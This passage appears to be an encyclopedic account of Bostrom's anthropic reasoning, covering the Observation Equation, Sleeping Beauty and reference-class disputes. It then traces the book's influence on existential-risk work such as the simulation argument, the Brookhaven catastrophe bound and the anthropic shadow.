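We might be able to carry out a further case, UN++. In 2100 a world government learns that gamma-ray bursts will probably hit human settlements, and it vows to multiply the human population for every burst that happens. Under SSA, it should then expect the bursts not to happen. Bostrom replies that adopting the plan would be a sign that no bursts were coming but would not prevent them, just as a falling barometer does not cause rain.

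Joe's case appears to conflict with David Lewis's Principal Principle, roughly the principle that if you know an event's objective chance, your credence in the event should match it. Lewis made an exception for people with "inadmissible" information, such as news from the future. Bostrom counts Joe's birth rank as inadmissible, because objective chances summarize what happens in the world and leave out who or where you are.

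These replies rule out psychic powers, but Adam should still expect the deer and Joe should still expect the zero. Bostrom finds this "deeply counterintuitive" but has no further argument against anyone willing to accept it.

### Observer-moments

Bostrom's solution starts from the fact that you can be unsure what time it is as well as who you are. An observer-moment is a brief time-segment of an observer. Under the Strong Self-Sampling Assumption (SSSA), you should reason as if your present observer-moment were a random sample from all the observer-moments in its reference class. In one example, Mr. Amnesiac is the only observer who ever exists. He spends two hours in Room 1 and then one hour in Room 2, and he can't remember how long he has been anywhere. By SSSA, he should always be two-thirds confident that he is in Room 1. The result is the same whether observer-moments last five seconds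 or an hour, as long as they are all the same length.

SSSA alone does not remove the paradoxes, because Adam's present moment is still improbably early if billions of people follow him. In chapter 10, *Observation Selection Theory*, Bostrom therefore also lets different observer-moments have different reference classes. Unlike Adam that morning, people born centuries later know whether Eve conceived. If he leaves their observer-moments out of his reference class, his own are typical of that class whether or not he has descendants. He should then give the deer its ordinary chance of 1 in 10,000, and Joe can go back to 10 per cent.

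### The Observation Equation

Bostrom turns this into a formula:

Pα(h|e) = (1/γ) × Σ [ Pα(wσ) / |Ωα ∩ Ω(wσ)| ], summed over every σ in Ωh ∩ Ωe

The sign ∩ denotes the members that two classes share, and vertical bars around a class denote the number of its members.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α | The observer-moment that is reasoning |
| Pα | The credences of α |
| h, e | The hypothesis and the evidence |
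| Ωh, Ωe | The possible observer-moments of which h is true, and those of which e is true |
| σ | A possible observer-moment of which both are true |
| wσ | The possible world that contains σ |
| Ω(wσ) | All the observer-moments in that world |
| Ωα | The possible observer-moments in α's reference class |
| γ | A constant that makes the credences in h and in not-h add up to 1 |

In words, you take your prior credence in each possible world and divide it equally among the members of your reference class in that world. You then discard the members whose evidence differs from yours. Your credence in h is the fraction of the remaining credence assigned to members for whom h is true.

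In a paper for a Stanford meeting on the multiverse and string theory, Bostrom (2005) explained that the division in the Observation Equation excludes SIA, which would give a world more credence merely for containing more observers. He added that observer-moments outside your reference class count for no more than rocks.

In Incubator, tails creates one black-bearded man and heads creates a white-bearded man as well. Suppose that each spends one hour in the dark and one in the light, and count each hour as one observer-moment. There are then four observer-moments if the coin landed heads and two if it landed tails. For a man who has just seen that his beard is black, the equation gives:

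| His reference class | Share from the heads world | Share from the tails world | Credence in heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| All observer-moments | 1/2 ÷ 4 = 1/8 | 1/2 ÷ 2 = 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Those who know their beard is black | 1/2 ÷ 1 = 1/2 | 1/2 ÷ 1 = 1/2 | 1/2 |

The wide class reproduces the SSA answer, a two-thirds probability of tails. The narrow class gives Bostrom's fourth model, in which the man is 50 per cent confident of tails both in the dark and after the lights come on. A man who sees a white beard becomes certain of heads. The book's passage about him misprints "white" as "black" in one place and "Heads" as "Tails" in another.

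These are the same credences as in the naive model, which Bostrom had dismissed as incoherent in chapter 4. He had argued that a man in the dark should be two-thirds confident of tails on the supposition that his beard is black, and should therefore be two-thirds confident once he sees that it is. He still accepts the first claim, but he now says the man's information changes in other ways when the lights come on. The man no longer knows "I am now in the dark", and the words "this observer-moment has a black beard" refer to a different moment from before. This shows a gap in the old argument, but it gives no positive reason why the passing of an hour should be evidence about how the coin fell.

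The Doomsday argument has the same gap. In Leslie's example, learning our birth rank raised our credence that there will only ever be 200 billion humans from 5 to 98 per cent, because we compared ourselves with everyone who will ever live. If our present reference class contains only people of roughly our era, and there are equally many of them on both hypotheses, our credence stays at 5 per cent. Bostrom considers the argument inconclusive because nobody has shown that we must use the wider class, though he does not say that using it is irrational. He is blunter in the *Preprint archive* on the book's website, where he writes that he thinks the argument's conclusion is not valid.

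### How narrow the class can be

The tidiest rule would be to include in your reference class only observer-moments that you could not tell apart from your own. If your toe hurts, a person whose finger hurts would be outside your class. This rule is precise, and it gets rid of all the paradoxes of chapter 9.

Bostrom rejects it because it brings back the problem of freak observers. In a Big World, someone has exactly our experiences whether the background radiation is at 2.7 kelvin or 3.1. If our reference class contains only people with exactly our experiences, then everyone in the class observes 2.7 on either theory, and the measurement is not evidence for one theory over the other.

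Bostrom gives a smaller example with three rooms. On one theory, two occupants have black beards and one has a white beard, and on the other the numbers are reversed. You start with equal credence in the theories and then see that your beard is black. If your reference class includes all three occupants, the equation gives the first theory a probability of 2/3, which seems right. If it includes only black-bearded people, the equation gives 1/2.

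The reference class therefore has to include some people whose evidence differs from yours, but it need not include many. Suppose you add only people whose observations differ slightly from yours. If the 2.7 theory is true, nearly all of them will be ordinary observers, who read 2.7. If the 3.1 theory is true, most people in your class will be victims of random illusions, and their readings will be scattered. Your reading of 2.7 is therefore again evidence for the 2.7 theory.

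Anyone who rejects the advice to Adam and Joe also needs a reference class narrower than the set of all observers. Bostrom adds that you should not exclude people for arbitrary reasons, though he doubts that "arbitrary" has an exact definition. He considers choosing the rule that would make the largest expected fraction of its users right, but calculating that fraction requires credences that depend on the rule. He suspects that some freedom in choosing the class will always remain. Most Bayesians accept that reasonable people can start with different priors about what the world is like, and he sees no reason to demand more agreement about where in the world you are.

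### Sleeping Beauty

Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and wake her on Monday. That evening they put her back to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. When Beauty wakes, she knows all this but doesn't know what day it is. How confident should she be of heads?

Adam Elga says Beauty should be one-third confident of heads when she wakes. If she learned that it was Monday, he argues, she should be 50 per cent confident of heads, since nobody has tossed the coin yet. So "Monday and heads" is as likely as "Monday and tails", which is as likely as "Tuesday and tails" because the two tails awakenings feel the same. Only one of these three equally likely possibilities has heads. David Lewis says she should be one-half confident, because she knew all along that she would wake and so has learned nothing relevant.

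Bostrom thinks the question has no single answer until we know who else exists and which of them are in Beauty's class. Suppose her class contains her awakenings and N other observer-moments, the same number however the coin lands. One of the N + 1 members is a waking Beauty if the coin lands heads, and two of the N + 2 are if it lands tails. The Observation Equation then gives

P(heads) = [1/(N + 1)] / [1/(N + 1) + 2/(N + 2)] = (N + 2) / (3N + 4)

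*Observation Selection Theory Applied*, the book's last chapter, does not state this formula, but its results are consistent with it. If the reference class contains only Beauty's awakenings, N is 0 and her credence in heads is 1/2. If she is the only person in the world and the class includes all her observer-moments, N is 2 and her credence is 2/5. The two additional observer-moments are one before the experiment and one after she learns that it is Monday. With a hundred outsiders, her credence is about 0.336, and it tends to 1/3 as N grows.

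Bostrom presents this as reconciling the two camps. Elga's answer fits a long series of experiments, in which about a third of the awakenings follow heads, and Lewis's fits a single experiment in an otherwise empty world. But the equation also makes Beauty's credence depend on bystanders who have nothing to do with the coin. She can avoid this by leaving them out of her reference class, though the equation does not determine whether she should.

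### The hybrid model

Bostrom returned to the problem in *Sleeping beauty and self-location* (2006) and rejected both standard answers. In Extreme Sleeping Beauty, Beauty wakes once if the coin lands heads and 1,000,001 times if it lands tails. By Elga's reasoning, she should give heads a credence of 1 in 1,000,002 when she wakes, although the coin is fair and nobody has tossed it. Bostrom compares this to the presumptuous philosopher's confidence in a large population.

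Lewis's view has an implausible consequence if tails leads to many awakenings. When Beauty learns that it is Monday, she should become almost certain of heads, because today is certain to be Monday if the coin lands heads and very unlikely to be if it lands tails. Bostrom imagines offering her a bet at this point. She wins $1,000 if ten fair coins all land heads, and otherwise she loses $100,000 and is woken a vast number of further times. By Lewis's reasoning she should be more than 99 per cent confident of winning, even though the chance is 1 in 1,024. Bostrom thinks she would be crazy to accept.

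In Bostrom's hybrid model, Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 when she wakes and stays there when she learns that it is Monday. If the experimenters run the whole experiment twice and she can't tell which run she is in, her credence on waking is 5/12, and it approaches 1/3 as the number of runs grows. Once she learns that it is Monday, her credence is 1/2 however many runs there are. The model therefore matches the odds at which she would break even over a long series of bets.

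According to the forum post *Sleeping beauty should remain pure*, this apparently means giving up Bayesian conditionalization, the rule that when you learn something, your new credence should be your old credence on the supposition that it was true. In the extreme case, Beauty rules out nearly all the situations she might have been in if the coin landed tails, yet she is no less confident of tails. Bostrom gives the same defence as in Incubator. The Beauty who knows it is Monday is a different observer-moment from her earlier self, so what she has learned is not quite what her earlier self was supposing.

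A bookmaker could still take advantage of her. At every awakening he sells her a ticket that pays a dollar if the coin lands heads and is refunded if today is not Monday. She is almost certain of heads on the supposition that it is Monday, so she will pay nearly a dollar. If it is Monday, he tells her so and buys the ticket back at her new price of 50 cents. He makes about 50 cents however the coin lands. Bostrom used bets to support SSA in Dungeon, so he can't easily dismiss this argument. The same trick works on the black-bearded man in Incubator, who would buy at 67 cents and sell at 50.

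### Is the choice of class too free?

Bostrom argues that the respectable uses of his theory hardly depend on the choice of reference class, in answer to the objection that you can apparently escape any conclusion you dislike by choosing a class that leaves certain people out. The argument against Boltzmann works if your class includes people who are just like you except that they see a slightly smaller orderly region. Brandon Carter's argument, which estimates how many improbable steps led to intelligent life from how late in the Earth's history we appeared, depends a little more on the choice. It would fail if your class contained only people who believe that their planet is 4.5 billion years old. The serpent's argument requires a much stranger class, one that puts Adam together with people born centuries later who already know what happened. Bostrom regards robustness to the choice of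 class as a mark of scientific objectivity.

This is a good defence of the theory's use in cosmology. It is less helpful with the disputed cases, because Bostrom's main reason for rejecting the class of all observers is that he dislikes its results for Adam and Joe. Testing a principle against clear cases is reasonable, but the equation cannot then be independent evidence about those cases. It also cannot settle a disagreement over Doomsday between someone who uses the class of all observers and someone who does not.

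Neal objects to comparing reference classes with Bayesian priors. He says that a prior expresses a belief about the world, whereas a reference class expresses an ethical judgement if it expresses anything, and ethical judgements should not affect what we believe about facts. The comparison seems to fail, since evidence can show that a prior was badly wrong but no observation could show that a reference class was. Reducing Suffering's *Anthropics without Reference Classes* treats the more basic idea of sampling from a "set of observers" as even more suspect than the arbitrary choice of class.

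Neal also proposes a test based on the principle that two reasonable people who share all their information should agree. He imagines giving an observer a companion and asks whether the two would agree. Suppose a friend sleeps beside Beauty and wakes on both days however the coin lands, with his memory of Monday erased too. He finds her awake on one day if the coin lands heads and on both if it lands tails. If each person's reference class contains only their own awakenings, then when he sees her awake he should be one-third confident of heads, while she should be one-half confident. They would still disagree after sharing all their information.

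The two people would agree on 2/5 if each used a reference class containing all the awakenings of both. Neal accepts that this restores agreement, but he points out that you would have to know everyone you might need to agree with before you could choose the class. This objection is stronger than the complaint that the choice is arbitrary, because it creates a problem for the narrow classes Bostrom uses to escape the paradoxes.

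Neal's method needs no reference class, because he considers only how probable it is, under each theory, that someone has exactly your memories. Beauty's experiences, in their every detail, are about twice as likely to occur with two awakenings as with one, so she and her friend should both give heads a credence of 1/3. The method also removes the Doomsday shift.

Neal's comparison cannot distinguish between theories in a Big World, the case that prompted Bostrom's inquiry, because someone there almost certainly has your memories whichever theory is true. Neal deals with the puzzles by considering only universes too small to contain such duplicates, and he warns that thought experiments with fantastic assumptions can mislead us.

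Bostrom's equation works in a Big World if the number of observer-moments is finite. For infinite worlds, Bostrom later proposed counting the observer-moments within some distance of you and letting that distance grow without limit. This works if the proportions converge, but they may not. He imagines an observer who sees one thing for a day, another for two days, the first again for four days, the other for eight, and so on for ever. The fraction of time spent on each keeps moving back and forth between about one third and two thirds, so the equation yields no result.

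## Reception and influence on the study of existential risk

Reviewers received the book warmly. Manson, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, called it lively and knew of no other book-length treatment of the subject. He agreed with Bostrom that SIA is false. Besides his doubts about surprise and specific evidence, he thought the choice of reference class was the key problem in applying SSA. He also found "a lot of inside baseball" in the Doomsday chapters.

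Bostrom's website for the book quotes only praise from three other reviewers. Christian Wüthrich (2004), in *Philosophy of Science*, found the book highly readable and recommended it to everyone in that field. Wouter Meijs (2005), in a journal on the history and philosophy of physics, thought it shed new light on problems ranging from traffic to Sleeping Beauty. Milan Ćirković (2003), in *Foundations of Science*, wrote that probably the worst thing one could say about it was that it was too short. Ćirković was not a detached judge, since he and Bostrom had published together in 2000 and wrote their reply to Olum in the year of the review, as Bostrom records in *Papers related to the Anthropic Principle*.

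In a 2005 review on the Bayesian Investor Blog, a blogger called Peter wrote that *Anthropic Bias* had convinced him the Doomsday argument was weaker than he had thought.

Much of the book's influence on the study of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential, came through papers that Bostrom wrote or co-wrote.

### The simulation argument

In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), Bostrom imagines "posthuman" civilizations that could simulate their ancestors in enough detail for the simulated people to be conscious. He estimates that simulating the entire mental history of humanity would take 10^33 to 10^36 operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10^42 operations per second.

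Let f_P be the fraction of civilizations like ours that reach the posthuman stage, f_I the fraction of those that want to run such simulations, and N_I the average number that each of these runs. The fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations is then

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) / (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1)

If one civilization in a thousand became posthuman, one in a thousand of those ran simulations of its ancestors, and each of these ran a billion, there would be an average of 1,000 simulations per civilization, and about 99.9 per cent of people would be simulated. Because the number of simulations each interested civilization runs could be enormous, Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilizations reach the posthuman stage, almost none that do are interested in simulating their ancestors, or almost everyone like us is simulated.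 He does not think we have grounds to rule out any of them.

Bostrom uses what he calls a bland indifference principle to get from "almost everyone like us is simulated" to "we are almost certainly simulated". If you know that a fraction x of people with human-type experiences are simulated, and nothing about your own experiences suggests which kind you are, your credence that you are simulated should be x. Similarly, he argues, if 30 per cent of people have a stretch of DNA with no noticeable effects and nobody has tested you, you should be 30 per cent confident that you have it.

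In a footnote, Bostrom cites *Anthropic Bias* for the full defence of a stronger principle that implies the bland one. The bland principle covers cases like Dungeon, where you know how many people are in each group but not which group you are in. The Doomsday argument requires a stronger principle, because in it you reason as a random member of all the humans who will ever live, even though you know roughly when you live. You can therefore reject the Doomsday argument and still accept the simulation argument. The bland principle also doesn't determine how likely it is that most people are simulated. SIA would make this more probable, because there would then be many more people with experiences like ours.

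Bostrom's website, *The Simulation Argument*, lists many replies. Brian Weatherson accepts the simulation argument up to its last step, but considers four readings of the indifference principle and argues that none of them supports the conclusion. Bostrom answers that Weatherson has misread the principle. Crawford points out that freak observers might outnumber simulated people as well as ordinary ones, and infers that the reasoning must be faulty. Bostrom suggests that the fault may instead lie with cosmological theories on which most observers are freak observers, and says that cosmologists now mostly use the problem to test their theories. He makes a similar argument against Boltzmann in *Anthropic Bias*.

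The original argument also contained a mistake, and a later paper offers two ways to fix it. The formula assumes that civilizations have the same average population before the posthuman stage whether or not they go on to run simulations. If those that never run any have far larger populations, most people could be unsimulated even when the formula puts f_sim close to 1. Thomas (2021), in *Simulation Expectation*, gives a new argument that we are probably simulated, designed to avoid some of the objections to Bostrom's.

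### A bound on cosmic catastrophes

Around 2000, some people feared that collisions in a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in New York could destroy the Earth. The collisions might create a black hole or a clump of "strange matter" that would swallow the planet, or cause vacuum decay, in which space drops to a lower energy state and a bubble of destruction spreads at the speed of light. According to a safety report, if such disasters were possible, natural events such as cosmic-ray collisions would be far more likely to trigger them than the accelerator.

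In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) warn against taking comfort from the Earth's long survival. Even if catastrophes typically sterilized each region of space every 10,000 years, observers would still find themselves on a planet that had been lucky so far. They therefore look for evidence without this bias. For example, if Mars had turned into a black hole, we could still be here to notice its effect on the orbits of other planets. Vacuum decay is harder to rule out in this way, because its bubble destroys observers at the moment they could first see it.

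For vacuum decay, they use the date when the Earth formed. Suppose that decay strikes at a constant rate, on average once every τ years, so that a region has a probability of e^(−t/τ) of surviving for a time t. If f(t) is the rate at which habitable planets would form at time t without any decay, the formation dates that observers find for their own planets follow the distribution

f*(t) ∝ f(t) × e^(−t/τ)

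The smaller τ is, the more strongly this favours early planets. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which would be surprisingly late if decay were frequent. Tegmark and Bostrom rule out a τ below 2.5 billion years with 95 per cent confidence, and below 1.1 billion with 99.9 per cent confidence. They conclude that natural catastrophes of this kind happen at most about once in a billion years. The Brookhaven report had put the accelerator's risk at no more than a thousandth of the natural risk, so they calculate that the accelerator's risk is at most one in a trillion per year.

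The paper doesn't name SSA, but it cites *Anthropic Bias* on selection effects, and its calculation treats the Earth's formation date as a random draw from the dates that observers find. The bound doesn't apply to catastrophes that human technology makes possible for the first time, such as nuclear war or engineered diseases.

In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005), the physicist Adrian Kent objected that most of these catastrophes can destroy a planet only after it has formed. A planet that forms late then has the same chance as an early one of surviving long enough to produce observers, so the risk cannot be inferred from the Earth's age. Kent withdrew the paper two days later. In the extended version of their paper, dated the same day, Tegmark and Bostrom thank him for spotting loopholes. They rely on the formation date only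 for vacuum decay, which could also destroy a region before any planet formed there.

Kent also objected that, on the most cautious assumptions, the Brookhaven report showed only that the accelerator's risk was a tenth of the natural risk. He further disputed that a one-in-a-trillion annual risk was "reassuringly small", because destroying the Earth would prevent all future generations from existing. A better estimate of the probability would not answer this last objection, which is about how much risk is acceptable.

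*Probing the Improbable* (2008) uses the episode as a lesson about safety arguments. The accelerator had been running for five years based on a flawed report before Tegmark and Bostrom found and closed the gap in its reasoning.

### The anthropic shadow

In *Anthropic shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom extended the warning to asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and nearby exploding stars. People estimate these risks from how often they have happened in the past. But no one can find a catastrophe in their own planet's past that wiped out all life there, so the three argue that the record makes the worst dangers look too rare. The editors of *Risk Analysis* chose the paper as their best of the year.

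In the paper's main example, there is a 50 per cent chance of a supervolcanic eruption in each period, and life has a 10 per cent chance of surviving one. Imagine 200 such planets. A hundred have no eruption, and life survives on ten of the other hundred. Observers on the 110 living planets find an eruption in the record on ten of them, or 1 in 11. In symbols, if P is the chance of an eruption and Q the chance of surviving it, then

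P(eruption | survival) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ) = 0.05 / 0.55 = 1/11

"Anthropic Shadow" (2010), by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, argues that people underestimate the risk of a catastrophe when they judge it from the history of a world that survived. In one example, a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. The true chance of the catastrophe is then 5.5 times higher than survivors would estimate from their own past. "Anthropic Shadow" concludes that we should have no confidence in estimates based on history for catastrophes that nobody could survive.

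Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but denies that we should multiply the observed frequency by 5.5. A planet's survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare. Suppose you find one eruption in 11 periods, and compare a true rate of 1 in 2 with a true rate of 1 in 11:

| Evidence | Which rate it favours |
|---|---|
| Life has survived for 11 periods | 1 in 11, by about 281 to 1 |
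| Given survival, the record contains one eruption | 1 in 2, by about 4 to 1 |
| Both together | 1 in 11, by about 72 to 1 |

Calculating the combined result directly gives the same answer. The probability of one survivable eruption in 11 periods is 11 × P × Q × (1 − P)^10. Q is the same for both rates, so it cancels, and the deadliness of eruptions makes no difference. The best estimate of the rate is the frequency in the record.

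Thomas explains the mistake with the fishing net from the start of Bostrom's book. If someone who knew the pond designed the net to catch every fish in it, the net's large holes are themselves evidence that the pond has no small fish. Likewise, we have to ask what our existence shows about eruptions before we ask what the record adds.

He also imagines Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars, where volcanoes threaten nobody. Unlike Jack, Jill could have discovered that life on Earth had ended. But they both know the same facts about the Earth's history. Thomas sees no reason why Jack should learn more about the rate of eruptions from knowing that he is Jack than Jill learns from knowing that she is Jill, so Jack can trust the record if Jill can.

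This is convincing for a single planet but less clear in a large universe. If a vast number of planets have the same eruption rate, some will have survivors whichever rate is true. Under SSA, with a reference class of observers at our stage of history, our survival is then no evidence about the rate, and only the 4-to-1 ratio in favor of frequent eruptions remains. SIA restores Thomas's answer, because the lower rate leaves about 281 times as many planets with survivors. Thomas reaches the same answer without SIA, by arguing that we should treat the chance of an eruption on Earth like the chance of heads on an ordinary coin. The disagreement resembles the one over fine-tuning, where White took this universe as given and Bostrom did not.

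Thomas makes the same criticism of Tegmark and Bostrom. If we count the whole 13.7 billion years without vacuum decay as evidence, the 95 per cent bound on τ rises from 2.5 to about 4.5 billion years. On his view, their correction for selection effects discarded good evidence and needlessly made the universe look more dangerous.

The anthropic shadow remains a familiar idea among people who study existential risk. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Anthropic shadow* defines it as a bias that causes us to underestimate the risk of extinction. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, argues that the shadow makes it more likely that a sterilizing catastrophe is long overdue, and so could be triggered by surprisingly small human actions, such as those that warm the climate. If Thomas is right, this argument rests on a false premise.

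### Evolution and the Great Filter

Carl Shulman and Bostrom applied the book's ideas to artificial intelligence in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Some people had argued that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it too. An objection to this argument is that its evidence is subject to the selection effect Bostrom had illustrated with life on Earth.

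The strength of the objection depends on the choice between SSA and SIA. Suppose that intelligence evolves on either one suitable planet in a thousand or one in a trillion, and that the universe is large enough to contain observers in either case. Under SSA, with a reference class of evolved observers, our existence favours neither hypothesis. Under SIA, it favours the first by a billion to one, because the first hypothesis predicts a billion times as many observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom also look for evidence undistorted by the selection effect, such as signs of intelligence in animals that evolved it separately from our ancestors.

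SIA has a less cheerful consequence for our future, which involves the "Great Filter". This is Robin Hanson's name for whatever prevents almost all lifeless planets from producing a civilization that spreads visibly through space. The filter could lie in our past, if life or intelligence rarely evolves, or in our future, if civilizations like ours rarely last. In *Where Are They?* (2008), Bostrom hoped that the search for extraterrestrial life would find nothing, because finding life elsewhere would suggest that the early steps are easy and the filter lies ahead of us.

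Katja Grace argued in 2010 that SIA supports the same worry without any such discovery. Suppose that one planet in a billion produces a spreading civilization. If the filter is early, perhaps one planet in a billion reaches our stage, and nearly all of those go on to spread. If it is late, perhaps one in a thousand reaches our stage, and one in a million of those spreads. A late filter then gives a million times as many civilizations at our stage, so SIA favours it by a million to one. Although SIA cancels Leslie's Doomsday argument, it gives this other reason for pessimism about our future.

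SSA can also lead to this conclusion. If spreading civilizations contain nearly everyone and belong in our reference class, we are about a million times more likely to find ourselves at our early stage if the filter is late. This shift does not occur if the reference class contains only observers at our stage. Unlike Leslie's version, Grace's argument requires astronomical evidence that spreading civilizations are rare.

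*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) also denies that favouring larger populations defeats the Doomsday argument, but it reasons from how observers might be distributed across the universe. It puts the current annual risk of global catastrophe above 0.2 per cent. The bound limits future births, so humanity could last much longer if the birth rate fell sharply. To last as long as the Sun in its present phase, humanity would need an average population of no more than about 10,000. A defender of SIA can answer that there is no Doomsday shift between hypotheses that agree on how many civilizations reach our birth rank. The paper's conclusion resembles Grace's, but that alone does not show that she influenced it.

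### LessWrong and Armstrong's decision theory

People discussed Bostrom's ideas online before the book came out. The day after he announced his thesis on a mailing list in 2000, a member named Eliezer objected that the Doomsday argument would have predicted the end of the world soon after the Industrial Revolution. Bostrom (2000) replied much as he does to Korb and Oliver in the book.

Writers on LessWrong, a forum about rationality, and on related blogs later adopted the book's vocabulary. They kept using the terms SSA, SIA and reference class after many of them had come to prefer SIA, and Carlsmith used both abbreviations in the title of his essays against Bostrom's view. Reducing Suffering credits Bostrom with helping to organize and advance the field in a "classic" book, but tries to do without the book's central ideas and recommends thinking of yourself as all your copies at once.

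This approach is close to Stuart Armstrong's in *Anthropic decision theory*, which cites *Anthropic Bias*. Armstrong asks what people in these situations should do, rather than what they should believe, and the answer depends on how much they care about one another.

Incubator illustrates this. Heads creates two men and tails creates one, and in the dark each man may buy a ticket that pays a dollar if the coin landed heads. Both men will reason alike, so each should consider what happens if everyone buys. At a price of x dollars, heads brings a gain of 1 − x to each of two men and tails brings a loss of x to one. If they care about the total amount of money, the expected gain is

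1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1 − 1.5x

They should buy at any price below 67 cents. If they care about the average instead, the expected gain is 1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x, so they should buy only below 50 cents. The first group bets as if it accepted SIA and the second as if it accepted SSA, although the two may differ only in what they value.

This explains why appeals to betting, which Bostrom used to support SSA in Dungeon, do not settle the choice between SSA and SIA. It also gives people working on existential risk a way to choose policies before resolving the theory. But it moves part of the dispute into ethics, where people disagree just as much about totals and averages. Astronomers who measure the background radiation also want to know its temperature, and a rule for placing bets does not obviously settle what they should believe.

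### Work in 2026

Researchers still use the book's framework. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) asks whether the existence of life supports the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which many histories are equally real. It cites Bostrom on selection effects and describes the self-indication assumption (SIA) as controversial. Its argument depends on treating the existence of life as evidence. The paper argues that the fact that nobody could observe a lifeless world explains why we don't see one, but not why there is life.

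*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* goes further in adopting Bostrom's approach, accepting a form of SSA and also trying to solve the reference-class problem. Suppose Alice knows that she was born in Wales but nothing about the populations of Wales and the United States. If she initially treats every possible split between the two populations as equally likely, learning where she was born raises her credence that Wales is the larger from 1/2 to 3/4. If she widens her reference class to the United Kingdom and North America, the probability of being Welsh becomes the British share of this population multiplied by the Welsh share of the British. The paper concludes that a wider class introduces more unknown proportions but doesn't change what Alice should believe, provided the class is large enough for the question.

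Applying the method to the search for life elsewhere shows that the early appearance of life on Earth doesn't rule out the possibility that life is very rare.

Their condition on the size of the reference class matters most in the cases that troubled Bostrom. A class large enough for a question about how many people will ever live has to include people not yet born, whereas Bostrom escapes the Doomsday argument by allowing us to leave them out.
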